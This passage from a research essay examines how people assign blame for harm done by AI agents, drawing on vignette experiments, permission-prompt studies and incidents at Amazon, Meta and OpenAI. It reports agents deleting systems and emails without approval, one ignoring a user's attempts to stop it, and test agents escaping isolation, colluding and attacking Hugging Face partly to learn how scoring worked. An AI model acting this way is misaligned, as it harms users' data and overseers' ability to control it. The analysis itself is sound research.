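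The researchers think that people spread responsibility over more parties when the AI has more parts. If so, it is odd that nearly all of the drop was in the human's ratings. The paper reports that the AI's causal rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The two components averaged 73.5 for causation and 74.6 for blame, and the blame average was about the same as for the undivided AI.

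A simpler explanation may be that readers of the split story hear about the AI's decision twice and in more detail. The story describes how the language model turned Henry's vague request into a plan and directed the other component to hack the bank, then adds that the AI decided on the hacking by itself. A longer description of an undivided AI might have had the same effect.

If the result holds outside this story, the way a company describes an agent could affect how people judge the company that used it. "Cursor, running Claude, deleted the database" might make PocketOS seem less responsible than "PocketOS's AI deleted the database", although both are true. Nobody has tested this with companies, and the components in the experiment had no separate makers for participants to blame.

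### Three explanations in one story

At medium agency, the AI breaks the law, chooses the means and acts last. Any of these could explain why participants rated it above Henry, and the experiments only partly separate them.

Acting last isn't enough by itself to draw more blame than Henry, since the AI also acts last at low agency and scores below him there. But acting last may still add to blame. In the split story, the language model worked out the steps and the acting component carried them out, and participants rated the acting component higher (78.4 against 68.7, p = 0.026). This is the closest the experiments come to comparing the planner with whoever acts last, but the story also states that the acting component worked "autonomously", which makes the comparison less clear.

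The AI's causal rating rose from 62 to 80 when it chose the hacking, even though it committed the same crime in both stories, so the choice of means seems to matter. Causal superseding could produce a similar rise, because Henry's lawbreaking should lower the AI's rating at low agency, and he doesn't break the law at medium agency.

The necessity/sufficiency model shows how much of the shift in blame broken rules alone could explain. With the illustrative values used earlier for a command and a grant of access, Henry's request and the AI's hacking each have a strength of 0.91 when both break a rule. When only the AI breaks one, its strength is 0.96 and Henry's is 0.46. The model gets the direction of both changes right and predicts that Henry's rating will change more than the AI's. But it gives the two equal ratings at low agency, where both break a rule, while participants rated Henry 20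 points higher.

Something besides broken rules therefore seems to affect how people assign blame. People may find it hard to imagine an AI refusing an order. In the model, this would make the AI's obedience less abnormal and so less of a cause.

In the first experiment, about 26% of participants' own explanations referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm, so they don't support one account over the others. These figures are only weak evidence because people aren't always good at identifying what influenced them.

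The bank story is also limited as a test of how permissions affect blame. Robbing a bank is illegal whether or not anyone tells the AI not to do it, and nobody gave the AI access to the accounts. It got in by finding security flaws and bypassing protections. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, used a working token, and whether it broke a rule depends on how one reads its instructions. None of the five experiments varied what the AI was allowed to do or what its credentials let it do.

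Bank hacking is also unlike most of the failures that users of agents report. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies these failures. Actions outside the scope of the task made up 7.5%, consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2%, and bypassing or disabling a security control, the category closest to the bank story, made up 1.3%.

### An experiment on instructions and access

A better experiment would vary instructions and access separately. A practical reason to do so is that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, concludes that a permission system should distinguish the limits on an agent from the user's request.

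Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to update the company's mailing list, and an administrator gives the agent a login. The agent decides to delete thousands of customer records it considers obsolete. But the records belong to current customers, and the company loses their orders.

One version of the employee's message would explicitly permit the agent to delete old customer records, another would not mention deletion, and a third would prohibit it. The story should also state that the message is only text for the agent to read. Otherwise some participants will assume that software enforces the prohibition and that the agent bypassed it.

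Access is harder to vary. If a narrow login doesn't give access to the records, the agent has to bypass a control to delete them, which is a further breach. If it does give access, a broad login makes no difference to the harm. One solution is to call a login broad only if it gives more access than the task requires. In the narrow version, the mailing list is part of the customer records, so the agent must be able to change them to do its job. In the broad version, the list is a separate file, and the administrator could have issued a login for that file alone. The agent does the same thing with the same power over the records in both versions, but only in the broad version could the administrator have prevented the deletion and still let the agent do its job.

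Combining three instructions with two kinds of access gives six versions. In all six, the agent chooses the deletion and carries it out itself, so any difference in blame must come from the permissions. Two further changes, made only to the version with explicit permission, would separate the other explanations. In one, the employee orders the deletion because they mistakenly believe the records are obsolete, so the agent no longer makes the choice, but the employee is not a criminal. In the other, the agent writes the command but an ordinary scheduling program runs it overnight, so the agent no longer acts last.

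| Change to the story | If broken rules matter | If choosing the means matters | If acting last matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee prohibits the deletion instead of permitting it | Agent rated higher, people lower | No change | No change |
| The login reaches more than the task requires | Administrator rated higher, agent lower | No change | No change |
| The employee orders the deletion | No change | Agent rated lower | No change |
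| A scheduler runs the command | No change | No change | Agent rated lower |

If more than one of these explanations is right, the design would show which has the larger effect. The second row depends on people regarding unnecessary access as improper, so the researchers should ask participants whether they do. They should also collect separate ratings of cause and blame for the agent, the employee, the administrator and the agent's developer.

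The study would need more people than the bank experiments, which had between about 50 and 85 per version. Ratings in those experiments typically had a standard deviation of around 30 points, so an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions would require about 140 people in each, or 850 for the six main versions. Testing whether broad access changes the effect of a prohibition by 10 points would take about twice as many people. The researchers would then need to repeat the study with other harms, such as an unwanted payment or a leaked file, before drawing conclusions about agents in general. A further version could have the agent find the login in an unrelated file, as PocketOS's agent did, to test whether people distinguish between access given deliberately and access left available through carelessness.

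The versions in which the employee doesn't mention deletion may be the most useful, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent shouldn't do. If participants judge silence like permission, they will see an agent's overreach as serious only when someone thought to forbid it, and they will hold the people who wrote the instructions more responsible. If they judge silence like a prohibition, they are assuming that an agent should know better. These versions also come closest to the PocketOS case, because on the narrow reading of PocketOS's git rule, its agent had no specific instruction about deleting cloud storage.

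## What does it count for that a person approved the action?

An agent whose instructions don't cover a situation can stop and ask. If a person says yes and harm follows, a human decision comes right before the harm, unlike in the PocketOS deletion. People might see the person who approved the action as the obvious cause, or they might see the approval as a click that anyone would have made. Their judgment depends largely on what the agent asked and what the person understood, and current products differ a great deal on both.

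### Four ways of giving permission

People give agents permission in roughly four ways. They can hand over a standing credential, such as a token that works until someone cancels it. They can write rules in advance, for example that the agent may read files but never delete them. They can approve or reject each action when prompted. Or they can leave that decision to automated review, in which an AI model decides whether an action may go ahead.

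*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave decisions to a model that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and gave the user no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

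Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The browser's console showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. So an accident investigator who finds that the approval setting was on can't assume that a person approved a particular action.

A permission can also outlast the task it was meant for. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it, and the agent still had that access if they reopened the session later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or cancel a permission afterwards. (Products change quickly, so some of these details may already be out of date.)

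Telling an agent to ask first is different from using software that makes it ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox without anyone's approval and carried on when she told it to stop.

### How people answer the prompts

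Yan then compared three permission designs in a study of 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

One group of participants approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

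| Permission design | Participants | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 34 | 40% | 40% |
| A model refers some actions to a person | 44 | 46% | 46% |
| The person writes rules in advance | 35 | 67% | 60% |

The people who wrote rules in advance let the most overreach through. Their rules settled little, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. A person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. After adjustment, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people asked to approve each action. It also blocked about 15 points less than the group with the reviewing model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple tests.

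The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved them 46% of the time.

Participants did distinguish between requests. Among those asked to approve or reject each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach a user fails to stop.

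The study took about 11 minutes and participants had nothing real at stake, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own money. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the original, smaller sample gave similar results.

Yan counts an action as overreach if it goes beyond the assigned task. But someone who reads a request to add $12 of travel insurance and says yes has now authorised it, and may well want it. The figures therefore measure how often people agree to things they hadn't asked for, not how often they make a mistake. An approval is harder to interpret when the person didn't take in what they were agreeing to.

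### Why a yes becomes routine

People who use agents at work get many permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle them. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, according to the study. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed before the survey had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming.

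In the survey, though, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests may be harmless.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, mostly by damaging, deleting or leaking them. Problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, which some call "YOLO mode", and in 31 the approval prompt told users too little. A few reports had both problems. Some prompts contained a long, hard-to-interpret command. Others contained a short one, such as a command to run a project's setup script, which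 looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

These reports show that "the user approved it" can describe quite different decisions. Someone who turns on automatic approval decides once about all future actions, while someone who answers an uninformative prompt decides about one action without learning what it is. Because the reports only cover failures, they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

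### How often agents exceed their authorisation

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In each task, the agent can finish the job properly but can also do something its user didn't authorise. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The researchers deliberately left such actions technically possible, so the results measure whether agents keep to their instructions when their access doesn't stop them.

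The researchers ran every task on 24 combinations of model, settings and agent software. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort).

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect that in one of them the agent will go beyond what the user authorised. That claim is too strong for everyday use, because the researchers built a source of pressure into every task. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified beforehand, so they may have missed others.

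When agents consulted the user before finishing, they exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. This is an association, and agents that ask may be more cautious in general. The simulated user's policy was also to refuse unauthorised proposals, whereas Yan's participants approved at least 40% of them. With real people, asking would probably stop fewer of these actions, although some would become authorised because the user had knowingly agreed to them.

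### What the causal research predicts about approvals

None of these studies measured blame, but the necessity/sufficiency model gives some idea of how people might judge an approved action. Suppose a deletion required both the agent's command and a person's approval. It also required access, but standing access is nearly certain, so it can be left out of the calculation. As before, let P, the ease of imagining an act, be 0.6 for an allowed act and 0.1 for a forbidden one. For a routine approval, which people give almost every time, let P be 0.9.

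| Agent's command | Person's approval | Strength of the command | Strength of the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an instruction | Routine | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Breaks an instruction | Against company policy | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 |
| Allowed | Routine | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| Allowed | Against company policy | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 |

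People assign very little causal blame to a routine approval when the agent's command broke an instruction. But they readily see the approval as a cause, whatever the agent did, if it broke company policy, for instance because deletions need a second signature.

An approval can also stop the command from breaking the instruction, if the person who gives it has the authority to lift that instruction. In the table, the score for a routine approval then rises from 0.19 to 0.64, while the score for the command falls only from 0.99 to 0.94. The model therefore predicts that people will see someone who gives a valid approval as more of a cause of the harm, but the agent as only slightly less of one.

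There is some reason to think approval would excuse the agent more than that. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants gave the AI a clearly lower causal rating when the user ordered the bank hacking than when the AI chose it. An approval falls between these cases, because the agent thinks of the action and the person agrees to it. The formula also treats the two acts as independent, but a person can only approve what the agent proposes.

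Judgments may change as overreach becomes more common, because an action that agents often take is less abnormal statistically, even though it is still forbidden. Suppose this raises P for a forbidden command from 0.1 to 0.3. The command's strength hardly changes, falling from 0.99 to 0.97, but the strength of a routine approval rises from 0.19 to 0.37. People who know that agents often overreach may be less likely to overlook someone who approved a request with little scrutiny. The agent's breach would still matter, just as the professor's common breach did in the pen story.

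### What the person knew

These calculations leave out what the approver knew. In several experiments by the psychologists Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado, what a person knew made a large difference to how much participants saw that person's act as a cause. Sometimes participants judged an unusual act to be more of a cause than a usual one only if the person could have foreseen its consequences.

Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, used animations about two drivers, Tom and Ben, who together take both central parking spaces at a market one Friday and block a delivery truck. Tom parks there every day, but Ben had not parked there before that week. When a sign had told the drivers about the truck, participants rated Ben 6.07 and Tom 4.86 as causes on a scale from 0 to 10. When there was no sign, the two drivers' ratings did not differ reliably.

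In a second experiment, the truck could come on any day instead of only on Fridays. This time, how often Ben parked there had no detectable effect, whether or not the drivers knew about the truck. This is a reason to be cautious about the predictions for routine approvals, because an approved command also leads to harm only some of the time.

Kirfel and Lagnado (2019) suspected that people see a rare act as more causal because the person doing it can better foresee the result. *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* tests this with a story about two colleagues whose coffee machines together cause a power failure. Participants gave a causal rating of 5.52 out of 7 to a colleague who used a machine for the first time and 4.54 to one who used it daily. Participants also thought the first-time user was much more likely to know what the other would do. When the colleagues worked on different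 floors and had never met, the difference in causal ratings was no longer reliable.

In *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) argue more generally that these judgments depend on what a person knows rather than how unusual the act is. They limit this claim to human actors, and it can't explain why people also see a rare coloured ball as more causal. Nobody knows whether people would judge an AI agent the way they judge a person or the way they judge an object.

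A broken rule also affects people's judgments less when the person who broke it didn't know they were doing so, as with the gardener who was deceived about his instructions. In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips (2022) repeated 12 earlier studies of causation, freedom and other judgments and found this pattern. An employee who approves a deletion against a policy they have never seen should therefore stand out as a cause much less than the table suggests.

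### Prompts that nobody read and prompts that said too little

The reason for a person's ignorance also matters. Some participants in *Causation by Ignorance* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2021) read about a doctor who gives a patient a new drug that causes leg cramps, and others read similar stories about a garden or a bakery. Across the stories, participants gave characters who knew about the danger an average causal rating of 6.22 out of 7, compared with 3.96 for characters who didn't know.

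In a second experiment with 150 people, nobody in the stories knew about the danger, but someone had sent an email about it. In one version, the doctor sees the email but doesn't read it. In the other, the system marks it as spam and deletes it before she sees it.

| Average rating out of 7 | She didn't read the email | The system deleted the email |
|---|---|---|
| She caused the harm | 5.73 | 3.52 |
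| She could have known | 6.02 | 3.55 |
| She is to blame for not knowing | 6.09 | 2.75 |

Participants also completed a sentence about how the harm could have been avoided. When the doctor had ignored the email, they tended to imagine that she had read it. When the system had deleted it, they more often imagined that someone else had told her or that the email system had worked properly.

A person who approves a command without reading the prompt is like the doctor who ignored her email. People are likely to rate that person as a major cause, even though the person didn't know what they were approving. An uninformative prompt is more like the deleted email, because the information never reached the approver, so people are likely to see the approver as less of a cause and think more about whoever designed the prompt.

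The prediction is less clear for someone who turned on automatic approval. That person chose not to receive the information, much like the doctor who left her email unread. But the doctor only had to open one message, while users of coding agents may face hundreds of prompts in a session. People who hear only about a single missed warning will probably judge the user more harshly than people who know how many requests there were.

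Other approvers read the whole prompt but misunderstand it, a case that neither version of the doctor's story covers. People would presumably ask whether someone in the approver's job should have understood the command, and would expect more of an engineer than of a travel agent. Such misunderstandings may not be rare even among software practitioners, since almost half of those interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they understood agents' behaviour only partly or not at all.

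The two lines of research suggest opposite effects for a habitual yes to an unread prompt. The approval is ordinary, which should make it less noticeable, but the person could easily have avoided their ignorance, which should make it more noticeable. The effect of avoidable ignorance may well be stronger. Causal ratings were 2.2 points higher for the unread email than for the deleted one, while Icard and colleagues found that an event's rating rose by only 1.0 point when the event was unlikely, on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough, partly because Kirfel and Lagnado's participants judged both versions of the story, which may have made the contrast more obvious.

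### Testing the effect of approval

No published experiment appears to have tested how blame depends on whether a person approved a particular action by an AI agent and what they understood about it, so the predictions above are untested. The bank-hacking experiments had no approval step. The hospital study *In the loop, out of sync* came closer, but it compared types of supervision by a nurse rather than approvals given with and without understanding.

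The story about an agent that deletes customer records while updating a mailing list could fill this gap. The employee's message would not mention deletion, and the agent would do the same thing in every version. Only what happens just before the deletion would change:

| What happens before the deletion | Predicted causal rating of the employee |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks only whether to "finish the update", and the employee says yes | Low |
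| The prompt lists the records, and the employee says yes without reading it | High |
| The prompt lists the records, and the employee reads it and says yes | Highest |

A version with no prompt would provide a baseline. If the employee's rating is no higher with an uninformative prompt than with no prompt, people are giving the uninformed approval no weight. If it is higher, people are blaming the employee for the click itself, regardless of what the employee knew.

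Researchers could then vary whether the prompt was the employee's first that day or the two-hundredth, which would show whether people blame the employee less for mistakes made when tired. They could also add a company policy that requires a manager's signature for deletions, and vary whether the employee has heard of it. The study should ask participants to judge the agent and its developer as well as the employee. An agent that describes a mass deletion as finishing an update could seem deceptive, and people might then blame it more than an agent that never asked for approval.

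## Whom do companies, employees and the press hold responsible after an incident?

After a real incident, the first people to name a cause often have something at stake, such as a product to defend, and they may control which facts become public. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, have nothing to gain from their answers and all read the same facts. The incidents below, at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, all made news in 2026. They can show that a pattern of blame occurs but not how often, because many incidents never reach the press and those that do tend to be unusual.

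### Amazon and "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times reported in February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and Amazon's reply.

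Amazon also published a statement blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon is citing a norm about access, which in its account was broken because someone's role on the system was set up wrongly. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The statement doesn't mention what Kiro did or who set up the role. Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but didn't explain whether the engineer had changed that setting or approved the deletion.

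Some employees saw it differently. One senior employee described this outage and a second one as small but "entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an agent fix a problem without intervening. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. On this account the missing safeguard was supervision, and whoever decided how engineers could use agents shares the responsibility. (Amazon denies that the second event affected AWS.)

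Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that an AI agent made this one. Amazon's argument shows that the access was dangerous whoever used it, but the agent may still have been a cause of the outage, which probably wouldn't have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller change. "User error" is also a strange defence for Amazon. It developed, deployed and used the agent, so the mistake was Amazon's whoever made it. The label mainly protects the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon offers to outside developers.

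### Two cases of bad advice

In March, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the contributing factors. Fortune (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reported that the note had mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" too, but that this reference was soon deleted. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. The company said the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate advice, and denied that AI-written code was at fault.

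The same month, Meta had an incident that also began with bad advice. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the agent posted a wrong answer there. For almost two hours, employees then had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The Verge's headline, *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), names the agent as the cause. The Information also called the agent "rogue" and reported that it had acted without approval. Meta's spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data.

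Amazon named the person who acted on the advice, while journalists covering Meta named the agent. Abnormal inflation could explain part of this difference, since Meta's agent reportedly broke a norm by acting without approval. But Amazon, unlike the journalists, also had a reason to protect its AI tools from blame.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the safety researcher whose case Yan cites, directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an autonomous agent with access to her email, to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. It deleted hundreds of emails without it, and she had to run to her computer to stop it because she couldn't do so from her phone.

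Yue gave two explanations in posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The technical one was that her inbox was so large that the software had to compress its record of the session, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction. She also blamed herself for a "rookie mistake", because she had become overconfident after the method worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She judged herself by the caution expected of a user, and especially of a safety researcher. None of the quoted posts criticises the developers of software that can lose a safety instruction without warning.

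Tom's Hardware reported that many readers reminded Yue of the danger of giving an unpredictable system access to important data, and told her that OpenClaw would have obeyed a plain "stop". At an industry conference, the researcher Kate Crawford used the case to ask how companies test their agents. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her warning about companies that respond to harm by claiming that "the algorithm did it".

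The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the deletion to an agent that malfunctioned by "ignoring" a safety rule. Yue says the agent had lost the rule. Breaking a rule seems less causal when the rule-breaker doesn't know it, so readers of her account may see the agent as less of a cause and the software's design as more of one. However, the lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting emails while she tried to stop it.

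### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident was "driven by a combination of OpenAI models". It disclosed that it had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. It also credited its security team with discovering the activity but did not mention any earlier warnings.

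Early headlines focused on the models. Two examples are Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). OpenAI's statement did not use the word "rogue".

Five weeks later, OpenAI published a much longer list of causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It said that training had reinforced some forms of cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. It also said that OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring on these tests and that staff had responded too slowly to early signs. In late May, one team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Axios put the human decisions in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and reported that a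 security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI cited the norm that agents should stay within their assigned tasks. But it did not publish the prompt it had given them, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether anyone had told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone. In some of their recorded reasoning, the agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", which suggests that the boundary was recognisable even if nobody had stated it.

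OpenAI also invited outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems, so someone who read only METR's report would learn much more about the agents' choices than about the staff's.

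OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings.

### People who share a task with an AI

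Yue's readiness to blame herself resembles what Nyilasy and colleagues call AI-induced human responsibility. In their four studies of a bank's loan team, people held a human more responsible when the other team member was an AI. Participants divided the responsibility with sliders from 0 to 100, where 50 was an even split and higher numbers meant more responsibility for the person being judged. Each participant read about only one kind of teammate.

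| Study | Participants | The team's mistake | Human being judged | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminating against applicants | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 in both versions | Falsifying clients' finances | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | | Putting wrong numbers on files | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Lending more than clients could repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
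| 4 | 601 in both versions | Discriminating against applicants | A person called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | | Discriminating against applicants | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

(The paper gives the 64.6 as 65.6 in one place, which is where its largest difference of 14 points comes from. The lower figure fits its overall estimate better.)

In the first study, participants took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, but they still gave the AI slightly more than half. In the story about falsified finances, people disagreed more about how to split responsibility between an employee and an AI (a standard deviation of 22.7 points) than between two employees (10.8 points). Most people apparently split it about evenly between the two employees.

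The second study found no reliable difference between the serious mistake and the minor one. An AI teammate raised the human's share by 12 points, and the AI's apparent lack of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them. The third study tested whether people take the blame because working with an AI threatens their sense of worth, and found no evidence of this. In the fourth, participants protected themselves somewhat, giving themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave Jo, but the AI teammate raised both shares by a similar amount.

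Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split would have been the right answer, because the stories gave no reason to favour either member. But banks usually expect employees to check what their software produces, so a participant could reasonably hold the employee more responsible. The sliders also forced a trade-off, because any responsibility taken from the AI went to the human, whereas the bank-hacking experiments used separate scales. Nobody had a job at risk, so the studies can't show whether employees would accept this much responsibility in front of a manager.

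### Describing AI in human terms

Headlines about "rogue" agents that "decide" to delete things might shift responsibility from people to machines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a general version of this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with Americans recruited online. They analysed answers from 815 people, 718 of whom read three articles about either language models or recommendation systems.

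The researchers wrote two versions of each article with the same content. In one passage, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible in six short stories about harm. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies.

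The human-like language made no detectable difference to the rankings. With both technologies combined, the results were 6.4 to 7.3 times more likely if the language had no effect than if it had one. These ratios, called Bayes factors, count as moderate evidence for no meaningful effect. For language models alone, the evidence was also moderate for developers (4.9) but inconclusive for users (2.6) and for the AI (2.8).

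There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to news about incidents. First, the rankings may be hard to change. Reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI made another 97 people think much worse of AI's effect on society, but the evidence favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers. Second, the articles described AI in general, and the experiment did not vary the wording of the stories of harm, for example by comparing "Kiro decided to delete the environment" with "an engineer used Kiro to make changes, and it deleted the environment".

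On average, participants ranked the user most responsible (about 1.8, where 1 is most responsible), followed by the developer or deployer (2.0) and the AI (2.2). Most of the stories were about someone who used an AI's output or passed it on, such as a student who copied a wrong answer, so this order may not hold for an agent that acts by itself.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. Her 2019 article on the idea discusses the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, and the operators at the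 Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Participants blamed the AI in Carro and Lagnado's basic bank-hacking story far more than its user, which looks like the opposite of what Elish describes. But they knew from the story that the AI had chosen the crime by itself, while the loan stories left open which team member was at fault. Perhaps people blame the nearest human when it is unclear who did what, and blame the AI when they know it chose a plainly forbidden act. An experiment could test this by telling some readers of the loan stories that the AI made the error.

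Elish's idea also requires that the person blamed had little control, which ratings of responsibility can't establish. The AWS engineer is the most plausible example among these incidents. If someone else had set the permissions too wide, and AWS had dropped its usual second approval, calling the outage "user error" would blame a person who had few ways to prevent it. But the published facts don't show who set up the role, and Amazon did not name anyone. Yue is a weaker example, because she chose the agent and gave it access to her email. She lacked control only once the deletion had started.

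Crawford's "accountability laundering" is a different danger, in which people blame the machine instead of the company. OpenAI's first statement comes closest to this, since it named the models first and left out the missed warnings. But OpenAI had built the models and chosen to test them with fewer safeguards, so naming them could hardly clear the company. PocketOS's cloud provider had neither built nor deployed the agent, so it was better placed to benefit when its chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI".

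### Reviews that record every condition

Many technology companies review outages, and these reviews often try to list every contributing factor instead of finding one culprit. Amazon calls its process Correction of Error and applies it to incidents whether or not customers noticed them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on methods from other fields, including a classification that Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation accidents. The classification covers an operator's unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the quality of supervision and the decisions of the wider organisation. For the AWS outage, the unsafe act would be Kiro's deletion, and a reviewer would also have to record the wide permissions, the missing second approval and the decision to let agents work on live systems.

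Shortly after OpenAI's first statement, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers, The Decoder reported. The investigators would ask what motives drove an agent's behaviour and how its training and deployment had produced those motives. Such investigations would cover more than METR's own work at OpenAI, which left out the earlier incidents in training.

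The evidence that such reviews change whom people blame is indirect. Between July and August, OpenAI's list of causes grew, and some headlines shifted from its models to its staff's decisions. But the review also revealed new facts, so we can't tell whether its format caused the change. Two earlier experiments also offer indirect support, though neither used an incident review. In one, giving people more evidence about a crash removed the small difference in blame between a self-driving car and a taxi driver. In the other, people gave single causes lower ratings if they had first rated pairs of causes. A direct test would give one group a headline that names the agent and another group a full list of conditions, then ask both groups how much they blame each party.

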